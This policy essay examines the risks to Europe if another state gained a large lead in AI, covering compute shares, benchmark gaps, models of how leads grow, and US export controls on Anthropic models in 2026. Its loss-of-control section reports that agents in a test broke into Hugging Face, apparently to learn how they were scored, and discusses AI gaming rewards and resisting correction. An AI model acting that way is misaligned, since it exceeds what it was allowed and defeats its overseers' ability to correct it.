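# Risks to Europe from a rival with superior AI, and how European states could secure themselves

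## Europe's position in AI and its possible rivals

Governments treat artificial intelligence as a security matter because general-purpose AI systems can do military and intelligence work as well as office work. A model that repairs a company's software can also look for vulnerabilities in another country's software. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable systems, and European states mostly rent or download them. A European state therefore has to consider what would happen if another state gained a large lead in AI and used it to withhold systems on which Europe's economy relied, break into Europe's networks, win a conventional war or weaken nuclear deterrence. The most extreme case is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all other states and keep that position.

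Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These change every few months; in late October 2026 they included Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, both American companies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a further step. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, define it as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and acknowledge that some researchers reject the term.

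Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Training takes weeks or months on a large cluster of chips and produces a file of numbers called the model's parameters, or "weights". Running the model takes more chips every time somebody uses it. If the developer keeps the weights to itself, customers reach the model over the internet, and the developer or its government can shut them out. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. Pierre Stock, a vice-president at the French AI company Mistral, argues in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* that cutting off access becomes much harder once copies of the weights are all over the internet.

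A middle power is an advanced economy that matters in AI but cannot match the United States or China on its own. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts Europe in this group along with Japan and South Korea.

### Europe in figures

Negele and colleagues put the EU's share of the world's AI computing performance at nearly 5 per cent, against about 75 per cent for the United States and 14 per cent for China. The EU figure excludes the United Kingdom and Norway. The shares come from a 2025 dataset that captured only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represented government machines. They are based on where the machines are located rather than who owns them.

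Spending since then gives little reason to think the share has risen. Brookings expects five American companies to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. It will provide up to €10 billion of public money and hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. That €30 billion would be spread over more than one year, and even the full amount equals only about 5 per cent of what the five American companies are expected to invest in 2026. Other European projects would add to it, including French plans for €109 billion of investment in AI infrastructure. But European builders also face higher electricity prices, which for industry were 158 per cent higher in the EU than in the United States in 2023.

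Negele and colleagues judged in late 2025 that Europe's best models were 6 to 12 months behind the American and Chinese leaders. They gave the example of Mistral's Magistral Medium, which scored 75.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 88 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Mistral has since released a much larger model, Mistral Large 4, as a preview on 6 October 2026 and with open weights at the end of the month. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the preview as the best model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

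The best AI model from outside the two leaders is still far behind the frontier. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index, which moved to version 5 on 27 October. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who copies the official totals into a public gallery of models, lists Mistral Large 4 with a score of 26.

| Model | Country | Can anyone download it? | Score, index version 5 |
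|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | No | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Not yet at the time of scoring | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | China | Yes | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Yes | 26 |

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 even at its lowest effort setting. Mistral's model does best on office work (40.6) and worst on science (13.0). The 38 that some press reports give it is the preview's score on version 4.3.2, an easier mix of tests, so the two scores can't be compared. The lead has changed since October. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in November with 65, presumably on the new version, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. These scores make it hard to argue that Mistral has caught up, but they can't be converted into months, so they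 neither confirm nor overturn the estimate of 6 to 12.

Mistral Large 4's high score on one cybersecurity test mostly reflects what Mistral allows its users to do, and is not evidence of a technical lead. The test requires a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Mistral Large 4 scored 82 per cent, which Mistral calls the highest of any model, while GPT-6 Astra scored zero and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1 per cent because both declined the tasks. In the other two tests of the same cyber index, Astra beat Mistral's model by 63 per cent to 51 and by 37 to 16. A model that will carry out such tasks is still valuable to a defender in the middle of an attack.

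Mistral trained Large 4 on only 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. Noetra, a Japanese industrial consortium, plans a cluster of about 27,500 chips. The chips are American in both cases.

EU AI start-ups received roughly $2 billion in the first half of 2024, about 6 per cent of the $35 billion or more that investors put into AI start-ups worldwide. Mistral alone raised $3.3 billion in September 2026, at a valuation of $24 billion, according to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). European sums are growing, but from a very low base. Private AI investment in the United States came to about $286 billion in 2025.

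Of the four, talent is where Europe is least weak. In 2022 about 8 per cent of the world's top AI researchers worked in continental Europe and another 8 per cent in Britain, together more than the 12 per cent in Chinese institutions. A majority worked for American organisations. Some of those counted in Britain presumably work for an American company too, since Google owns DeepMind, the largest AI laboratory in London. Negele and colleagues write that Europe trains researchers well but loses many of the strongest to better-funded American employers.

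### Who acts for Europe

No single authority controls these assets. The EU institutions regulate AI companies and can pool money. The Commission's AI Office has unique legal powers to demand information from frontier developers, but it began with a budget of €46 million and has no mandate for defence or national security, which remain with the member states. The member states also take most decisions on export licences.

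France, one of the two nuclear powers, has Mistral, which signed an agreement with the French armed forces ministry in January 2026. France also has a national AI evaluation institute, INESIA, whose remit includes national security. The United Kingdom, the other nuclear power, is outside the EU and has no frontier developer of its own apart from Google's DeepMind. But its AI Security Institute, which started in 2023 with £100 million, has wide access to the leading American models for testing. Negele and colleagues regard it as the most advanced body of its kind in Europe. Germany, the EU's largest economy, had no equivalent when they wrote, and its experts were spread across half a dozen ministries and agencies.

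Estonia and Norway are small states that border Russia, and neither can train a frontier model. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four approaches for countries that cannot do everything: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several sources. A small European state can specialise only if it has the right industry, and the other three approaches depend on what larger states do.

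These states also disagree with one another. France at first opposed EU participation in Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement for securing the supply of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure, but the EU joined in late June 2026.

### Russia, China and the United States

For defence planning, a rival is any state that could use an AI lead against a European state, even if the two are formal allies. Three states could qualify, for very different reasons.

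**Russia** has the clearest record of hostile intent. Its invasion of Ukraine brought large-scale land war back to the continent. It has a large nuclear arsenal but no frontier AI industry. In July 2026 six laboratories, four American and two Chinese, had a model above 50 on the version of the index then in use, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

Russia can, however, use models developed elsewhere. The best Chinese open-weight models score higher than Mistral's, and Russian engineers can download either as easily as anyone else. They need little hardware to start, as a compressed version of Mistral Large 4 runs on four to eight of Nvidia's recent chips, though running thousands of copies at once takes a data centre. Downloaded models would also lack some of the developer's safeguards, since Mistral warns that the protections on its online service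 do not automatically carry over.

But a model that everyone can download gives no country an advantage. For Russia to have better AI than its European opponents, it would need something they could not get, such as unreleased Chinese models, Chinese computing capacity, or stolen weights. Otherwise, it would have to make better military use of the same tools. Negele and colleagues point to China's material support for Russia in the present war, so it is reasonable to plan for outside help. The most serious version of the Russian threat therefore depends on what China decides to do.

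**China** has its own frontier industry, and how close it is to the American one depends on the measure. On version 5 of the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the leader by 12 points. On Arena, where users choose between anonymous answers, the highest Chinese entry ranked only 22nd in late November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), but it was just 39 rating points behind first place. Under the usual Elo formula, voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56 times in 100. China is far stronger in the physical use of AI. It accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024.

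China's main shortage is chips. Huawei reportedly made about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Chinese firms imported roughly a million American ones in 2024. China also cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Reported private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, though this excludes much of the money the state directs.

China is also less likely than Russia to fight a European state directly, and the more immediate concern is European dependence on Chinese technology. Chinese open-weight models cost very little, which weakens the commercial case for Europe to build its own. A Chinese developer can't withdraw a model that a European hospital has already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new ones. Industrial equipment that needs continuing support from a Chinese supplier is more vulnerable to a cutoff. Brookings expects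 some regulators and security services to refuse Chinese controllers in critical systems at any price.

**The United States** leads on nearly every measure above. It is also an ally, and most European states rely on it for their defence through NATO. Planners still count it as a possible rival because its government has the legal means to interrupt Europe's access to AI and has recently used them. In June 2026 an export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. In August Reuters reported a draft State Department letter telling partner governments that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Brookings reads the wording as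 broad enough to cover an independent European or Japanese effort. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes Mistral's sales pitch to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI.

Whether an ally belongs on the list of possible rivals is contestable, and much of the case against including the United States comes from the same events. The June directive applied to foreigners in general, also affected American users, and did not last. The August letter was an undated draft, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone would send it. Coercion would also hurt the United States, because its chip industry needs European lithography machines and optics. Most importantly, a European government that treats its protector as an opponent may weaken its protection against Russia. The EU's decision to join Pax Silica suggests that most European governments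 still find this last argument persuasive, or at least see no better option.

Those who count the United States among Europe's possible rivals argue that a state that depends on a single supplier is exposed to whoever governs that supplier next, whether or not Washington is hostile today. This seems right, but it justifies some precautions much better than others. Keeping a tested open-weight model in reserve costs little and would also help in a technical failure or a Chinese embargo. A measure that makes sense only if the United States turns on its allies needs much more evidence than one suspended service and an unsent letter.

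## How a lead in AI could become decisive power

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research institute RAND). The United States leads in AI on nearly every measure, but its present lead falls well short of that. It cannot dictate terms to China, and it did not stop France from opposing Pax Silica.

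A rival could do Europe great harm with much less than a strategic monopoly, so doubts about that extreme case are no reason to dismiss lesser ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes such a monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", meaning superiority at every level short of nuclear war. Russia might be able to seize part of a Baltic state with even less, by being stronger in one region for a few weeks.

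*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in a decisive advantage the "dominance doctrine" and reconstructs it from the public statements of AI researchers and company heads. The doctrine depends on four steps. First, AI systems take over AI research, so a small lead grows into a large one. Second, the leader turns its better AI into economic output and new weapons. Third, it does so before rivals can copy or steal the technology. Fourth, it decides to use what it has. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 41 per cent. At 50 per cent per step, it is 6 per cent.

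### AI research done by AI

Human experts still limit how fast AI improves, because they choose the experiments and check the results. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that once AI systems do most of this work, progress would depend on how good the best available system is at research, and the leader would own that system. Shortages of chips or electricity could still slow progress, but the same systems might design better chips. On this view, any gap can only widen. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* concludes that middle powers would therefore never catch up.

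"Can only widen" is too strong, because knowledge also leaks to followers, and imitating a known result is usually easier than finding a new one. Sytsma built an economic model of two blocs, a leader and a follower, to work out which tendency wins. Let *x* be the gap in the quality of their AI and *z* the gap in how widely their economies use it. Without the parts of the model that deal with chips, capital and the leader's initial head start, the gaps change each year as follows:

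change in *x* = −*a*·*x* + *β*·*z*

change in *z* = *ρ*·*x* − *b*·*z*

Here *a* is the rate at which technology spreads to the follower, and *b* is the rate at which the follower catches up in use. *β* is how strongly wider use improves the AI, through data and experience, and *ρ* is how strongly better AI encourages wider use. If *a* and *b* are positive, both gaps grow when *βρ* is larger than *ab* and close when it is smaller.

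Suppose that *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2, so that *ab* is 0.06. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the gap closes, though it takes about 16 years to halve. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gap grows, doubling about every 13 years. All these values lie within the ranges that Sytsma tried. A lead can therefore become permanent without a sudden jump in AI abilities, but this may take decades. Even when the gap is closing, the follower would spend many years behind.

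The gap grows much faster if *a* is negative, meaning that the leader's AI improves itself more quickly than knowledge leaks out. At Sytsma's most extreme value, −0.5, the gap doubles in about 17 months even if wider use adds nothing. Sytsma reached that value by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards quality, and that a quarter of the leader's advantage survives copying. The last assumption is a guess. No historical evidence fixes *β* or *ρ* either, so Sytsma let both run from 0 to 1. A government can use the model to see which conditions would make a lead permanent, but not to estimate how likely they are.

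The laboratories' own measures suggest that AI has begun to do AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures are ratings made by Anthropic's own models. At OpenAI, people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues judged in September that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for progress to feed on itself.

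Automated research does not yet appear to widen leads in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both use their models heavily for research, but their best systems were only one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index in October. If automated research were already widening leads, one of the two companies would probably be further ahead.

### What a lead of twelve months is worth

If a capability doubles every *d* months, a state that is *L* months ahead has 2^(*L*/*d*) times as much of it.

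| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 10.8 times |

The seven-month figure comes from METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. More recent estimates are nearer to four months, including one of 4.2 from the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2026. If Europe's best models are 6 to 12 months behind, as Negele and colleagues estimated, the leading models can complete tasks between 1.8 and 8 times as long as Europe's can.

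These ratios stay the same as long as both sides improve at the same speed. Suppose two states start level, but one doubles its capability every four months and the other every seven. After two years, the first has multiplied its capability by 64 and the second by about 11. The first is then about six times as capable, and the second would need another 18 months to reach the level its rival already has. The dominance doctrine requires a lead that grows in this way, which happens only if the leader improves faster than its rival.

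None of these numbers measures relative military power. An eightfold lead might mean that one state's model can finish software jobs that would take a person eight hours, while the other's can only finish one-hour jobs. That doesn't show how many missiles either state has or how well its soldiers fight. The military value of longer tasks also rises in jumps. A model that can barely complete a break-in to a power company's network is far more useful to an attacker than one that narrowly fails, even if it can handle tasks only 1.2 times as long. Once a model can complete the break-in, further doublings may add little.

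The number of copies of an AI model that each side can run also matters. The United States has about 15 times the EU's AI computing performance, so it could run about 15 times as many copies of the same model.

### From better models to output and weapons

Proponents expect advanced AI to produce new bioweapons, crippling cyberattacks, huge drone swarms, missile defences that weaken nuclear deterrence, and factories that make arms at unprecedented speed. Amadori and colleagues took this list mainly from RAND and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essays *Situational Awareness* (2024) did much to spread the doctrine. Some of these would take much more physical work than others. An attacker can use a new hacking tool as soon as it is ready, but a missile shield requires building thousands of interceptors.

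Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon for the sceptical reply. In an essay for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Sytsma's figures for such delays are 2.5 to 6.5 years to deploy a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to deploy a data centre. A capability that doubles every four months would double at least seven times before a new chip factory opened. In Sytsma's model, slow investment postpones a runaway lead but does not prevent it.

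Robots could shorten the delay. But Negele and colleagues found in late 2025 that AI still had trouble operating robotic bodies on its own, and that impressive demonstrations often relied on a human operator. China installs more than half of the world's industrial robots, so the state with the best models may not be able to build weapons fastest.

A single invention has rarely decided a contest between great powers. In the Second World War, Germany fielded the first long-range ballistic missile and the first operational jet fighter, but too late and in numbers too small to change the result. The atomic bomb came closest to being decisive. The United States was the only country to have it from 1945 to 1949, but this did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin or prevent Soviet scientists, with help from spies, from building their own bomb.

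Aschenbrenner prefers the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed much of a large Iraqi army in a ground campaign of 100 hours. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The military scholar Stephen Biddle had already disputed that explanation in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He noted that American marines with much older tanks also suffered few losses, and that Iraqi units made elementary mistakes in preparing their positions. Biddle argued that the new technology was so effective because the coalition could use it to exploit the many mistakes of a badly trained opponent.

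Even if Aschenbrenner is right about Iraq, a few months' lead in AI could become a 20-year lead in weapons only if AI made military research much faster. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if development continues without an agreed slowdown. At that speed, ten times the normal one, a 12-month lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress. A gap like that of 1991 would require a lead of two to three years, plus the time to build the weapons. No laboratory today has a lead anywhere near that large over its nearest competitor.

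### Copying and theft

A lead is worth less if others can reproduce it quickly. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models close the gap to the frontier within months. States without frontier laboratories can therefore get AI that is good enough for most purposes. The institute qualifies this with "for now", because the leading companies are trying harder to protect their work. The gap was still quite wide in October, when the best downloadable models scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leader scored 58.

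According to Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a reprinted *Foreign Affairs* essay, some analysts expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. How quickly rivals catch up depends heavily on what the leader publishes or sells. Rivals can learn from a model that anyone can rent, partly by training their own models on its answers. If a laboratory kept its best system for internal research, rivals would lose that source, and foreign governments would find it harder to tell how far behind they were.

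States that fall behind could still steal the leader's model. Rendall and colleagues note the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived, and since a model is a file, a thief who gets it has the complete product. But the thief also needs the chips to run it on a large scale, and has to keep stealing newer models, because when capability doubles every four months, a six-month-old model is behind by a factor of 2.8. Theft seems more likely to help a rich follower such as China stay close to the leader than to help a state with little compute catch up.

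### Whether the leader would use its advantage

Sytsma separates the capacity for dominance from the political will to exercise it. Amadori and colleagues describe the harshest use, in which the leader stops every other AI programme by threat or force, making its position permanent. Some proponents hope for a milder outcome, in which a group of democracies led by the United States gets far enough ahead to offer its rivals a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere if they give up advanced AI.

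The United States did not attack the Soviet Union after 1945 while it alone had the bomb, which gives some support to the hopeful version, but this is only one case and the monopoly was weak. In AI, companies hold the lead. CFR puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. A government would have to take control of its companies' systems, or at least direct their use, before it could exploit that lead. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic suggests that Washington can do this quickly when it wants to.

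A state that leads in AI might never have to threaten its allies, because a European government that knew it could not refuse would probably give way on trade or technology rules when first asked. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other governments, lists ways for the leading state to limit itself, such as writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour. Such promises are worth most if outsiders can check them, and they are most credible if the leading state makes them while others still have bargaining power.

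### The view that AI is a normal technology

A large group of researchers rejects the whole sequence because they expect AI to spread slowly. This view takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper classes electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. It separates inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption, which takes longest because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, needed decades to gain much from electric motors because they had to rearrange the whole building around them.

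In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He calculated that companies would find it profitable to hand over only about 5 per cent of tasks to AI in that time. Gains this small could not make one state dominant over the rest. But his task estimates are based on the language models of 2023, and models have improved greatly since then, so the 5 per cent now looks low.

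Amadori and colleagues call a broader group of such opinions the "replacement doctrine". Its adherents agree that AI will take over human tasks without overturning relations between states, but disagree about how many tasks. Some expect little more than better tools for office workers. The AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that language models can lead to AGI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic make some of the boldest forecasts, but they too have written essays in which AI automates most jobs and the international order survives.

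The gains from AI might also spread for an economic reason. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that the producers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the benefit, especially if several companies compete on price. Most of the other things an economy needs to profit from AI are outside the United States, so most of the gains would be too. According to the post, this depends on access to the best systems, which Europe can't take for granted.

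The two camps disagree mainly about whether AI can carry out adoption itself. If companies still need years of reorganisation by people, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, and a European state could keep up with a rival that has better models by using its own more effectively. If AI systems can redesign a company, write its software and run its machines, the history of electricity is a poor guide. Armed forces and intelligence services may also adopt AI faster than the civilian economy, because delay could give an enemy an advantage. The evidence so far favours slow change in the economy as a whole, but is much less reassuring about narrow uses such as hacking.

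### How a race could end, and where that leaves Europe

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by the same team as the paper on the three doctrines, works out what states would do if the fast view were correct. It assumes that no international agreement stops the development of dangerous AI, that AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, and that skill at this research then determines every other strategic capability. Under these assumptions, the superpowers race, and the race ends in one superpower's dominance, a war to prevent it, or humans losing control of the AI.

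*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that fast scenarios are easier to predict than most because a single factor decides the outcome. This claim rests on the third assumption, which leaves out the production delays and leaks described above. Since these could also affect the outcome, the model is better read as a description of the worst case than as a forecast.

A middle power that expects AI to make one country dominant may choose the "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. The patron would have to develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first, keep control of it, avoid a devastating war, and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forced it to. Most European states have in effect made this bet already by relying on the United States. War or loss of control would also hurt a neutral state, so the choice depends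 mainly on how the winner would treat its allies compared with everyone else. A European state that doubts it would be treated better has reason to seek commitments early, because it would have no recourse once its patron had won.

The paper allows for some exceptions among middle powers. The Netherlands could delay a superpower's programme by withholding equipment, though the paper predicts that superpowers would build their own supply chains within a few years. Nuclear-armed states could threaten to use their weapons, but the paper argues that such threats would be vague and hard to believe.

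**Preventive war.** A state that sees its rival about to win has a reason to attack while it still can. In the model, this happens if AI progress is predictable or visible enough for the trailing state to know it is losing. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the expected means of attack as cyberattacks on data centres, or physical strikes on them and their power supply. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that an adversary could accept a risk of nuclear war if it believed its sovereignty was at stake. Others hope the threat of sabotage would deter anyone from racing.

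Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival's AI programme. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. An attack might not destroy the programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either of them going to war over activity that looks harmless from outside. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They expect a race to add to the danger of war over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

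*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. The organisers frequently saw states that had fallen behind start a conflict near the end of the game to prevent a rival's permanent dominance, even when safety work had gone well. However, players risk nothing real, and the game presents transformative AI as a fact, while real leaders would have to infer it from uncertain intelligence. The games therefore provide some evidence of why governments might start such a conflict, but little evidence of how often they would.

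European states would suffer from such a war even if nobody attacked them. A conflict over Taiwan would interrupt their supply of chips and draw American forces away from Europe. A strike on a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on a NATO member's territory, so the allies would have to decide how to respond under NATO's mutual defence clause.

States that host a superpower's data centres would be the most exposed. Data centres are expensive to hide and often easy to damage. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East, in response to an American military operation. The strikes broke structures and cut power, and the fire suppression systems caused flooding. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iran's state media said that the Revolutionary Guard had chosen the facility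 in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work.

A European host in NATO would be better protected than Bahrain. But an enemy unwilling to attack the American mainland might see a site in northern Europe as a less risky target, especially for sabotage that it could deny. The risk grows with the importance of the work. An attacker is unlikely to target a centre that handles office workers' queries, but might want to stop one from training the leader's next model. Before approving a site, the host should find out what the site will be used for, who will defend it, and whether the host will have any say over its military use.

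**Loss of control.** Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding results, and a system can learn to get the reward in ways nobody intended. Rendall and colleagues worry that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would resist correction, because it could reach almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and was not switched off. It could harm people without hating them, by taking resources they need.

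AI systems already break rules that their developers set. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to find out how the test was scored. This is evidence that a leading laboratory can fail to confine its own systems, but these agents were far from superintelligent and OpenAI was able to act against them. Estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction differ too widely to guide a defence budget. Amadori and colleagues list 0 per cent from LeCun, 50 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton and more than 95 per cent from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk.

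The danger still affects European policy because, of the three outcomes, it is the only one that threatens every state regardless of its alliances. A system that had escaped American control would threaten France and China as much as the United States. European states therefore benefit when both Chinese and American laboratories work carefully, and a race that encourages both to skip tests is bad for Europe even if the United States is winning.

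AI progress could also level off before any of this happens. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* covers that case in less detail but still finds middle powers in a weak position. Less advanced AI could be used to develop disruptive weapons and manipulate people on a mass scale. If companies based in the superpowers automate large parts of Europe's economy, European governments lose diplomatic leverage to whoever can interrupt the service.

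## How Europe could be cut off from AI, chips and cloud services

Access denial means cutting a state off from the AI models, chips or cloud services it depends on. A supplier's government can do this without superintelligence if the customer has no good substitute ready. Russia sells Europe very little of this technology, so the threat comes from the United States and, for some models and equipment, from China. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in November 2026 that about 80 per cent of the technologies Europeans use come from outside Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas admite que 80% das tecnologias utilizadas vêm de fora da Europa* (2026). That figure covers far more than AI. For AI chips, Europe depends on a few American companies, above all Nvidia.

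*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states turn such dependence into power. Networks for payments or data tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and domestic institutions suited to using that authority. The state can then collect information from the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their two case studies is SWIFT, the Belgian company through which banks send each other payment instructions. In November 2018, after the United States restored sanctions on Iran, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks under American pressure, even though it is based in Europe and the EU opposed the sanctions.

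Anthropic required customers of its model Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A European ministry using the model would therefore have left a month of its work with an American company.

### What a government can cut off, and how quickly

An AI tool in a European office depends on chips, a data centre, a model and regular updates. A foreign government can interfere with each separately. The times in this table are rough estimates, except the one for hosted models, which matches what happened in June 2026.

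| What the government restricts | What stops in Europe | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of new chips | Building and renewing data centres, while installed chips keep running | Months to years |
| Cloud services | Email, files and every application stored there | Hours to days |
| A model on the developer's own servers | Every tool that sends requests to that model | Hours |
| New versions and security updates | Nothing at first, but the system gradually becomes outdated and less secure | Weeks to years |

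In the United States, the order can come from the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. These laws require government permission before a technology reaches foreigners, and the department can impose them on a single company by letter. Even a foreign employee's use of a controlled technology in California counts as an export to the employee's home country. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so companies comply with an order before contesting it.

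The supplier stops providing the service, and the European customer itself receives no order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns that sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows may use a model in the background. A ministry could therefore lose access to a model it didn't know it was using.

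### Mythos Preview and the European agencies

Anthropic restricted access to its strongest cyber model before the government did. In April 2026 it introduced Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme made up of 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations. Of the eight European national cyber agencies that POLITICO asked about the model, only Germany's BSI said it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it.

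Outsiders still benefited somewhat, because Glasswing members could report flaws in widely used software and its makers could fix them for everyone. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 critical flaws were found in a single month. But an excluded agency could not use Mythos to search its own government's systems.

The Decoder attributes Europe's exclusion to weak institutions. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, whereas the Commission's AI Office struggled with slow hiring and rigid pay. EU law gave the Commission little help, since most of a developer's obligations begin when it puts a model on the European market, which Anthropic had not done. HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz* gives more weight to Washington's role. According to this Hungarian report,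 Anthropic needed permission to share the model from the US government, which generally opposed giving it to foreigners.

In late May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June, but the terms were still undecided, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return (Info.sk, *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*, 2026). The American government intervened eleven days later.

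### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models with the same underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. At 11.21 pm Brussels time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US directive to suspend all access to the models by foreign nationals, wherever they lived. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the directive as apparently the first export control on specific AI models.

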